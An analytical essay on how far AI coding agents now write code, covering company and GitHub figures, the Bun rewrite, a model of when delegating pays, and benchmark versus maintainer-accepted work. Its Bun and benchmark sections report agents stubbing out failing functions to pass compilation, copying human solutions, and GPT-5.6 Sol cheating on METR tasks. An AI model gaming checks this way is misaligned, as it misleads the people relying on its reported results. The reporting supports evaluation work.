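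AI can write a growing share of code without people writing less. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, nearly all her own, and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, she still writes 160, more than before, but if it writes 90%, she writes only 80. Engineers vary widely, and some have stopped writing code altogether, but much of what AI writes may be code that would otherwise not exist. In a 2025 Anthropic staff survey, employees said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity and ignores quality.

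People also lose track of what a percentage refers to as they repeat it. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post that misreported 80% of merged code as 80% of engineers. If a few heavy users produce most of the code, the two percentages could differ widely.

### Company figures and public code

The share is much lower in public code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4.5% in mid-2026, or 2.6 million a week. But the same article puts GitHub's total at 275 million commits a week, and 2.6 million is less than 1% of that. The 4.5% must therefore be a share of a smaller total, about 58 million, presumably because most commits are private.

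This count covers only Claude Code, so it leaves out OpenAI's Codex and every other agent. It also misses code copied from a chatbot and commits from users who turned off the label that Claude Code adds to its work. The *Science* study tried to detect AI-written functions from any tool, which is one reason its 29% is much higher, even though the study is older. The true share of AI-written code on public GitHub is probably well above 4.5%, but we can't tell from this count how far above.

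Claude Code's share has grown only a little since February, when METR (2026) put it at about 4%. Over a slightly longer period, the share of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity more than doubled, according to an Anthropic study of Claude Code users. These trends are compatible because a project counts as active after a single commit by any agent. The share of active projects therefore shows how widely agents have spread, while Claude Code's share is one agent's portion of a growing total.

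Anthropic's 80% and GitHub's 4.5% therefore measure different things. Anthropic's staff have early access to new models, work with the people who build the tools, and have strong reasons to use them. Public GitHub includes students' exercises, hobby projects and old software whose maintainers may never have tried an agent. An ordinary software company probably falls somewhere in between, and neither number is a good estimate for it.

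### How far to trust the witnesses

Engineers can reliably report whether they still type code. Karpathy and Cherny use the tools every day and are skilled enough to notice bad work. Karpathy's account is especially credible because he had publicly taken the opposite view and because he reports the faults along with the gains. He says agents make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, and that anyone whose code matters should "watch them like a hawk".

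People are less reliable when estimating how much faster AI has made them, because they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. METR found in its earlier trial that developers' estimates can be quite wrong. Karpathy says the main effect for him has been that he can take on more projects, including some that would not have been worth the effort before.

Many of the people making these statements also have an interest in the answer. Cherny runs the product he praises, and roon works for its main competitor. Söderström's company is a customer of Anthropic, but he was speaking to investors, who like to hear that a company is ahead in AI. He was also describing Spotify's best developers, and didn't say what share of the staff they are. The statements may be true, but they are a poor sample, because people whose habits have changed completely have more to say than those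 who tried an agent and went back to their editor. If 5% of engineers have stopped writing code and are ten times as likely as the others to post about their habits, they will write about a third of the posts.

Some evidence comes from open-source developers, who have less at stake. When METR tried to run a new trial with them, more than in the earlier trial said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The pay was lower than in the earlier trial, which probably made them choosier, but METR thinks the main reason was that they expected more help from AI. Their behaviour supports what the better-known engineers say about habits.

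Broader claims need different evidence. In February, an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, spread widely. It described agents that build and test whole applications while the developer is away. Gary Marcus objected that Shumer had given no data to show that AI could write complex applications without errors. A large piece of software that other people can run and inspect is one way to answer such an objection.

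### A case that outsiders can inspect

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun is such a case. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig. Bun had persistent crashes and memory leaks, many of which the Rust language prevents. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate the whole program, 535,496 lines excluding comments, into Rust. The translation took 11 days, and he was the only engineer supervising it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes the process in detail and discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used a model the company had not yet released.

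He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tested the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code without the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. At peak, about 64 copies ran at once. This first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

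Sumner rarely fixed code himself, but he had to keep correcting the process. Early on, agents sharing the same files ran commands that hid or discarded each other's work. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that failed with empty placeholders. Each time, he changed the instructions and restarted the agents. He merged the result after Bun's entire test suite had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the agents had not skipped any tests.

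Outsiders can confirm some of this. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy on his computer. Sumner reports that the new version fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and broke), all since fixed. Several regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A million automatic checks had not caught one of these, in which a necessary step sat inside a safety check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the program worked in testing and failed for users.

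The port suited agents unusually well. The old program was an exact specification of what the new one should do. Its tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run unchanged on either version. The compiler produced a list of errors that many agents could work through in parallel. Sumner also knew the original well enough to tell when a translation was wrong. Most software projects have none of these advantages at the start, because people are still deciding what the program should do.

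Even here, the number of lines depends on what is counted. The old program had about 535,000 lines, the merge added 1,009,272, and by July the Rust code had about 780,000. A single project of this kind can also distort a company's figures. If a company merges four million lines in a month and AI writes half of them, adding a million-line AI-written port raises AI's share from 50% to 60% without any change in ordinary work.

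Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same job by hand. The agents cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. But he says the team would never have spent a year on it, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

### Who directs and checks the work

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work Claude directs, as well as how much code it writes. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates Anthropic's AI research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction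 while a person supervises.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The index covers research as well as programming, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of merged code. But it shows how a company can have AI write more than 80% of its code while people closely direct most of the work.

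The index also has weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the 26% is an all-or-nothing score, so it could rise sharply after a modest gain in autonomy. The definition of AL4 is also loose enough that it could cover both an engineer who reads every line and one who glances at the test results.

AI is also taking over the checking of code. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it merges, and human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, as judged by another copy of Claude. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, but this is an opinion from people who work for the company that makes Claude.

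Together, the reports are good evidence that agents now type most of the new code at the leading AI companies and for many early adopters elsewhere, but weak evidence about how much faster the work gets done or how good the code is. They also don't show how far agents could get alone, since even the Bun port needed an engineer who could recognise empty placeholders and stop the agents from writing more.

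## Explain a sudden change in habits

Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents between November and December 2025, and Spotify's best developers reportedly stopped writing code at about the same time. It seems odd that so many people changed how they work within weeks of each other if the models were improving steadily. Working out when delegation saves time shows how steady improvement could lead to such a sudden change, but a jump in capability, better tools or the winter holiday could also explain it.

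### When delegating pays

Suppose a task takes an engineer time *T* by hand. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes her time *c*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, she does the task herself. On average, delegating costs her

c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. If briefing and checking take half as long as the task itself, the agent is worth using once it succeeds more than half the time.

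One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* recommends weighing the same three quantities. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, uses a similar formula to estimate how much time a model saves. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task, while getting and reviewing a draft from GPT-5 took about 114 minutes, so *c*/*T* was 0.28. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human's 39% of the time, which is above the threshold, but trying the model first made the work only 1.12 times as fast.

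In the earlier 20-step example, a small gain in reliability raised the success rate from 36% to 54%. The table applies both rates to a task that takes two hours by hand and one hour to brief and check.

| Agent's success rate | Average time if she delegates | Compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 137 minutes | 17 minutes longer |
| 54% | 115 minutes | 5 minutes shorter |
| 82% | 82 minutes | 38 minutes shorter |

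She should do every such task herself at 36% and delegate every one at 54%. Delegating at 54% saves her only five minutes per task, so a complete change of habit can bring almost no gain in speed at first.

Developers seem to reason roughly like this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. But 51% said they skip the agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which the formula doesn't include.

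### How quickly the decision can flip

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, METR's estimate of the best time horizon grew by a factor of about 1.6. At the slope METR typically finds, that growth would raise an agent's success rate on a given task from 45% to about 55%. How much an engineer's habits change depends on how similar her tasks are. In this invented example, *c*/*T* is spread evenly over a range, and the agent has the same success rate on every task.

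| Range of *c*/*T* across her tasks | Share worth delegating at 45% | Share worth delegating at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0% | 100% |

For the share to go from 20% to 80%, as Karpathy's did, the range can be only about 0.17 wide. Few engineers have work that uniform. But people don't usually decide afresh for every task. If an engineer picks one way of working and mostly keeps to it, a small change in the average can move nearly all her work at once.

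Model releases make the switch more abrupt. A ten-point rise in the success rate would take nearly three months at METR's recent pace, but a user gets all of it on the day she changes models.

The calculation assumes that she notices every failure and can use nothing from a failed attempt. If she misses one failure in five, and each missed failure takes six hours to fix later, the two-hour task needs a success rate of 64% instead of 50%. More thorough checking would catch more failures but would raise *c*. If a failed draft still saves her a quarter of the work, a success rate of 33% is enough.

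*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much the second assumption affects the estimated speed-up. GDPval's 1.12-fold speed-up is calculated on the assumption that experts redo every rejected draft from scratch. If they could fix those drafts instantly, the speed-up would be 3.56-fold.

### The models and tools of those weeks

Agents that could edit files and run programs existed well before December. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) gives the launch dates of the main ones. The table also includes the models released late in the year.

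| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Agent modes in the code editors Cursor and Windsurf |
| February 2025 | Agent mode in GitHub Copilot, and a preview of Claude Code |
| May 2025 | General release of Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex agent |
| June 2025 | Google's Gemini CLI |
| Week before 24 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
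| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 |
| 25 February 2026 | General release of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent |

Users sometimes misremember this order. In January, Willison (2026) credited the change to "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November", and *November Inflection* (2026), a note on Martin Fowler's website, also dates both models to November. On a later page, Willison names GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2. Four notable models came out in under four weeks, so such recollections can't show which one caused the change.

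Opus 4.5 also cost much less than the previous Opus, as Willison (2025) noted on the day of its release in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Some engineers may have switched because they could now afford to use Anthropic's best model all day.

### Was there a jump in capability?

If the models suddenly became much better, their scores should have risen well above the earlier trend in those weeks. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who claimed a "step function improvement" since December, though he was describing his own company's field. Willison, a practitioner, thought the models had become "incrementally better" and crossed an "invisible capability line", which is the threshold explanation.

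From August to December 2025, the record on Epoch's index rose 4.7 points, almost exactly its usual pace of 14 points a year. GPT-5 reached 150 in August, and the record had barely moved by October, when it stood at 150.5. The new models then raised it to 154.7 in December, a gain of 4.2 points in two months, when the usual pace would bring 2.3. The difference equals about seven weeks of progress and brought the record back to its trend.

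A user who had last tried an agent in the summer would still have noticed four months of progress all at once. A jump confined to coding also might not show up in a broad index.

The best evidence for a real change comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who found that models' efficiency at using computing time for research began rising faster at GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on Epoch's index before that model and every 4.6 points afterward. The same coding agent carried out the experiments in every run, so better coding tools can't explain the change. Models' skill at choosing experiments can evidently start improving faster while their general scores rise at the usual pace, and the same might be true of their coding skill.

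But a steeper slope takes time to have an effect. After two weeks, a multiplier that doubles every three months would be 12% higher, compared with 3% higher if it doubled every 14 months. Karpathy announced his change of mind on 26 December, 15 days after GPT-5.2 came out. The slope of Anthropic's own index steepened in October, which would have added less than two points by the release of Opus 4.5. A break could explain such a quick change of habit only if many users were already close to the threshold.

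### Did better tools make the difference?

A better tool can have the same effect as a better model. If a tool cuts the time needed to brief a model on a two-hour task and check its work from 60 minutes to 40, the success rate needed to break even falls from 50% to 33%. A model that succeeds 36% of the time then becomes worth using, even though the model itself has not improved. If tools were the main cause of the change in habits, adoption should rise after new tools launch, and older models should become more useful in those tools.

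Adoption did speed up after tool launches earlier in 2025. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and dated the earliest trace in each. The number of projects with these traces began to grow faster at the end of February, when Claude Code was released, and faster still in mid-May, when several other agents came out. Growth slowed from September to December and then picked up sharply at the start of 2026.

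The table shows no similar wave of new tools just before that last rise, but it does show a wave of new models. Robbes and colleagues think the rise fits the reported improvement in models trained for agentic work. However, launch dates leave out gradual improvements to existing tools, and *November Inflection* credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. According to The Decoder, Karpathy had the impression that the models' intelligence had suddenly got ahead of the tools and integrations around them, which counts against better tools as the main cause of his change in habits.

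### Free time, publicity and imitation

An engineer decides whether to use an agent based on how often she thinks it succeeds, and her estimate may be out of date. Suppose she tried one in the spring, saw it succeed on one task in five, and went back to writing code herself. By November it might succeed on more than half of her tasks, but she won't know until she tries again. If a holiday or a famous programmer's post leads thousands of people to try again in the same fortnight, months of steady progress will change all their habits at once.

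The winter break did give people time to experiment. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026) describes using the break to build features he had put off for months, some of them from his phone. He was surprised by how well the new models did, though he says this was low-risk work with good automated tests.

The holiday can't have started the change, because Cherny had stopped writing code by hand before it and Karpathy changed his habits during December. Free time alone doesn't seem to explain the change, since many programmers also take time off in the summer, but agents spread more slowly in the autumn of 2025. Summer holidays are more staggered, so this comparison is only suggestive.

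There is better evidence for imitation. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. It compared engineers in the same week and broad division, adjusting for seniority and earlier coding activity. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it for the first time that week were 216% higher than when none had. For example, if an engineer's chance was 5% when none had used it, it would be about 14% when more than a quarter had.

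Part of this may not be imitation. Engineers under the same manager often do similar work, so an agent could become worth using for all of them at about the same time. Social influence also seems to explain who tries an agent better than who keeps using it, because colleagues' use had a weaker link with continued use. In groups where more than a quarter had used the tool, the odds of continuing were 66% higher. Compared with engineers who had never used the older Copilot in their editors, those who had used it most often were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep using it.

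### People who switched earlier, later or not at all

Many developers had adopted agents before December. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same group as *Agentic Much?*, estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by mid-October 2025. By late February 2026 the group's estimate was 22% to 29%. If the two estimates are comparable, about two-thirds of the projects with traces in February already had them in October. But a trace shows only that someone used an agent, so many of those projects could still have moved most of their work to agents in December.

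Organisations also started using agents at different times. Automattic and PostHog began in February or March 2025, Sentry and Datadog began between May and July, and use rose at Nvidia and MongoDB around the end of the year. The home-automation project ioBroker adopted agents across all its repositories almost overnight, which looks more like a decision by its maintainers than a gradual response to better models.

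The threshold explanation predicts that habits will change at different times for different kinds of work, because *c*, *T* and *p* vary with the work. Quispe and Xu studied 5,346 developers who began using Claude Code between April 2025 and January 2026. In the month they started, the average number of programming languages each developer used rose by 2.5, from 0.9 before. A Python programmer might need days to write something in Rust but only an hour or two to brief an agent and test the result, so even an unreliable agent could be worth trying. Quispe and Xu warn that some developers may have installed Claude Code because they had already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language.

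New projects also suit coding agents, since the agent has little old code to understand and the team has no established habits. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of agents in 72% of projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. The study included new projects only if they already had at least 100 commits, which may favour those built with agents.

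Some engineers felt no shift. Early in 2026 The Pragmatic Engineer reported meeting an engineer who programs embedded devices in Assembly and C and still wrote more code by hand than with agents. His agents may have succeeded less often, or their mistakes may have been harder to find. A reader of the same newsletter described an engineer who kept seeing basic errors because he was using Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet model instead of Opus. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that as late as October 2026, only 26% of 22,854 popular, active repositories contained instruction files for agents, although 60% of the 89 most popular did. Developers can use agents without such files, so these figures probably understate adoption.

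The change also took months to spread. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that the share of commits with an AI label rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The study counted only projects that had at least one such commit between December and April. A project whose first labeled commit came in February therefore lowers December's figure, which exaggerates the growth.

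This flexibility is also a weakness of the threshold explanation. If we can choose *c*/*T* for each person after seeing when she switched, we can explain any pattern. We can test the explanation only by measuring briefing and checking times first and then predicting who will switch next.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true at the same time. A better model raises *p*, a better tool lowers *c*, and a colleague's success changes an engineer's estimate of *p*. The main disagreement is over whether the success rate on a fixed set of coding tasks, with the same tools, rose much faster than usual in November and December 2025.

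The evidence best fits a threshold effect. After a slow autumn, several good models came out within a few weeks of each other, when many engineers were already close to finding it worthwhile to delegate work to a model. The holiday and colleagues' examples then spread the habit. Neither Epoch's index nor a ten-point change in success rates is precise enough to rule out a moderate jump in coding ability as part of the cause.

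Researchers could still test this by running the autumn's models and December's models in both the old and new versions of the same coding agent, on tasks that none of the models had seen. Suppose they got these success rates:

| | Autumn version of the tool | December version of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn model | 40% | 43% |
| December model | 52% | 56% |

Here the new model adds 12 or 13 points to the success rate and the new tool only three or four, so better tools could not have been the main cause. To find out whether 12 points was a jump, the researchers would also need to run earlier models on the same tasks. If the success rate had been rising by three points a month and the two models came out four months apart, a 12-point gain was on trend.

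Company logs could show whether the engineers who switched had just reached the point where delegating saved them time. The logs would need to record how long engineers spent briefing agents and checking their work, and how often they accepted the result. A company could also measure the effect of free time and encouragement by giving randomly chosen teams a few days to try agents, while every team kept the same models and tools. If those teams switched and the others didn't, the models had already been good enough, and the engineers had only needed a reason to try them again.

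## Check benchmark scores against work that people accept

A coding agent's success rate depends on what counts as success. Most coding benchmarks count a solution as successful if it passes automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to accept the code, and she also cares whether her colleagues will be able to read it later. So an agent that scores 60% on a benchmark can't necessarily do 60% of a project's work.

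### What automatic tests leave out

METR's *Research Update* (2025) directly compares the two standards. METR's staff gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent never saw the tests those developers had written for their own solutions, and its work passed them 38% of the time (give or take 19 points). The staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

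Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems, such as code that was hard to read. One also had a fault in its basic function that the developers' tests had missed. The agent had saved some work, but METR's staff guessed that a person would still need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took per task.

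Each fault was fairly easy to fix, but maintainers want pull requests with none of them. Suppose an agent meets each of five requirements (correct function, tests, documentation, formatting and readability) 80% of the time, and its faults are independent. It will pass the benchmark's tests 80% of the time but produce a mergeable pull request only 33% of the time. If it meets each requirement 95% of the time, the mergeable share rises to 77%. As with the 20-step task, steady improvement on each requirement can make acceptance rise quickly.

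These two projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, but a small team might accept rougher code for an internal tool. METR also used a basic agent and spent only a few hours improving its instructions. The reviewers were METR's own staff, who may have judged the code differently from the projects' maintainers.

### What maintainers accept

In a larger study published in March 2026, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of which was released in September 2025.

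The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and METR didn't tell them which pull requests came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes the tests on 50, and the maintainers accept 17 of those. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 17% divided by 0.68, or 25%, which is half its test score.

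The real results were similar. Adjusted acceptance rates were 24 points below test scores on average. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt. Human contributors normally get comments and revise, and one round of comments might fix many faults of style, so METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the baseline for the agents. Other conditions favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, one of the most common faults in the earlier study, and the tasks were small, with an average human solution of about 17 lines.

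### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details the task did not mention. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the task. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three bugs that the original developers fixed together.

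The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 84%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Models were running out of problems they could fairly be expected to solve, which someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken for coding ability levelling off.

METR's maintainers found fewer cases of good work that failed the tests. They reviewed failed attempts at 27 tasks and would have accepted a solution to only one. This may be compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, and those problems are more likely to have faulty tests. The maintainers also refused a third of the human changes, so they might have refused some correct solutions that the tests had rejected unfairly.

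A model can sometimes pass a faulty test because it has seen the answer in training. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the task does not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that parameter, recalled from the software's history. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a task's identification number, the model reproduced details of the official fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 had also memorized fixes.

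OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

A score of 80.3% is suspicious if 30% of the tasks are broken, because a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. To reach 80.3%, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

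Still, faulty tasks can't account for most of the rise. The early model solved at most 33% of the sound tasks (23.3 out of 70), even if all its passes came from them. The later model solved at least 72% (50.3 out of 70), even if it also passed every faulty task. So the success rate on sound tasks at least doubled in eight months, although memorization may have helped there too.

### When a model cheats

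Agents can also pass tests by breaking the rules. In METR's 2025 study, some agents found the human developer's finished solution on GitHub, and METR discarded those attempts. How evaluators count such attempts matters little when cheating is rare, but it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR (2026) tested Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software. METR normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. By that rule, Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success would have raised it to over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of these three figures a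 robust measurement.

The estimates can differ this much because they rest on a few long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. With the slope METR typically finds, the horizon would be:

| How the four cheating attempts count | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 4 out of 10 | 10 hours |
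| Not at all | 4 out of 6 | 36 hours |
| As successes | 8 out of 10 | 79 hours |

Someone who needs the work done gains nothing from cheating, so the most useful of Sol's figures is 11.3 hours, which counts cheating as failure. That figure may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had worked honestly. Excluding those attempts probably overstates its ability, because that assumes Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, and a model is likely to cheat most where it is stuck. A chart that counted cheating as failure for older models but as success for Sol would show a 24-fold jump caused only by the change in scoring.

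### How reliable the work has to be

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimate of the model's 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The model was much more useful to people who could accept a 50% success rate on long tasks, but little better for those who needed 80%. The true 80% horizons of recent models may be as much as twice METR's estimates, but even then Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would be more than five times as long as its 80% horizon.

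Many jobs need a success rate above 80%, especially if nobody checks the result. Suppose an engineer saves two hours by handing a task to an agent without checking the result, and each failure takes 20 hours to repair. She saves time overall only if the agent fails less than one time in ten. If a failure corrupts customers' records and takes 200 hours to repair, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time. She can accept a much lower success rate when she checks the work, but checking takes time. The 50% horizon is therefore most useful for work that someone will review, and is a poor guide to what an agent can do unattended.

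Very high success rates are also hard to measure. In 100 attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 99% fails once on average and one with a rate of 97% fails three times, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet if a failure loses 50 times as much as a success saves, only the 99% agent is worth using unattended.

### From benchmark tasks to real research

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that people read too much even into the 80% figures. It cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require the model to work with limited resources, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because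 in METR's 2025 study Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on real projects about as often as its time horizon predicted, though the difference was larger when people judged the work.

The human completion times can also mislead. METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. A ten-hour benchmark task could therefore take an hour for the person who would normally do it.

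OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks avoid some of these problems. OpenAI divides the tasks into two groups, those that take two to four hours and those that take four to eight. If we treat these as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's type of curve to the October results, the agents' 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours. On METR's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was roughly a working week, about 18 times as long.

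Success also varies widely by type of work. The figures below come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some categories are broader than others.

| Kind of task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
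| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Agents do well at monitoring, answering questions and explaining, but do worse at building software that must work inside a large existing system. A company could truthfully report a success rate of 75% or 25%, depending on the task it chose.

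These rates are also estimates, because OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents' work can also look finished but contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar. But an agent that often fails can still be very valuable to someone who can correct it. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

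Open-ended research is harder still. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment from July 2026 by Peter Kirgis and colleagues. They asked the researchers behind two AI papers to write out their research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the original researchers firmly rejected both papers.

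Most of the faults were in judgement. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. These faults would not show up on a benchmark where the agent is given a well-chosen problem and only has to produce a working solution.

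Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They had spent months on the same questions, so they may have favoured their own approach, but they were also well placed to judge what a good answer would require.

Work that an expert would accept may still achieve little. METR asked six models to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. But the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people achieve a 1% gain for roughly $2,500.

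### Is the gap closing?

A large gap between benchmarks and accepted work can persist while both improve at the same rate. If real tasks are always ten times as hard as benchmark tasks of the same nominal length, the real time horizon will be a tenth of the benchmark horizon, but it will double just as often. Forecasting when agents will be useful therefore requires knowing the size of the gap, while judging whether progress is speeding up requires knowing how the gap changes, which is much harder to measure.

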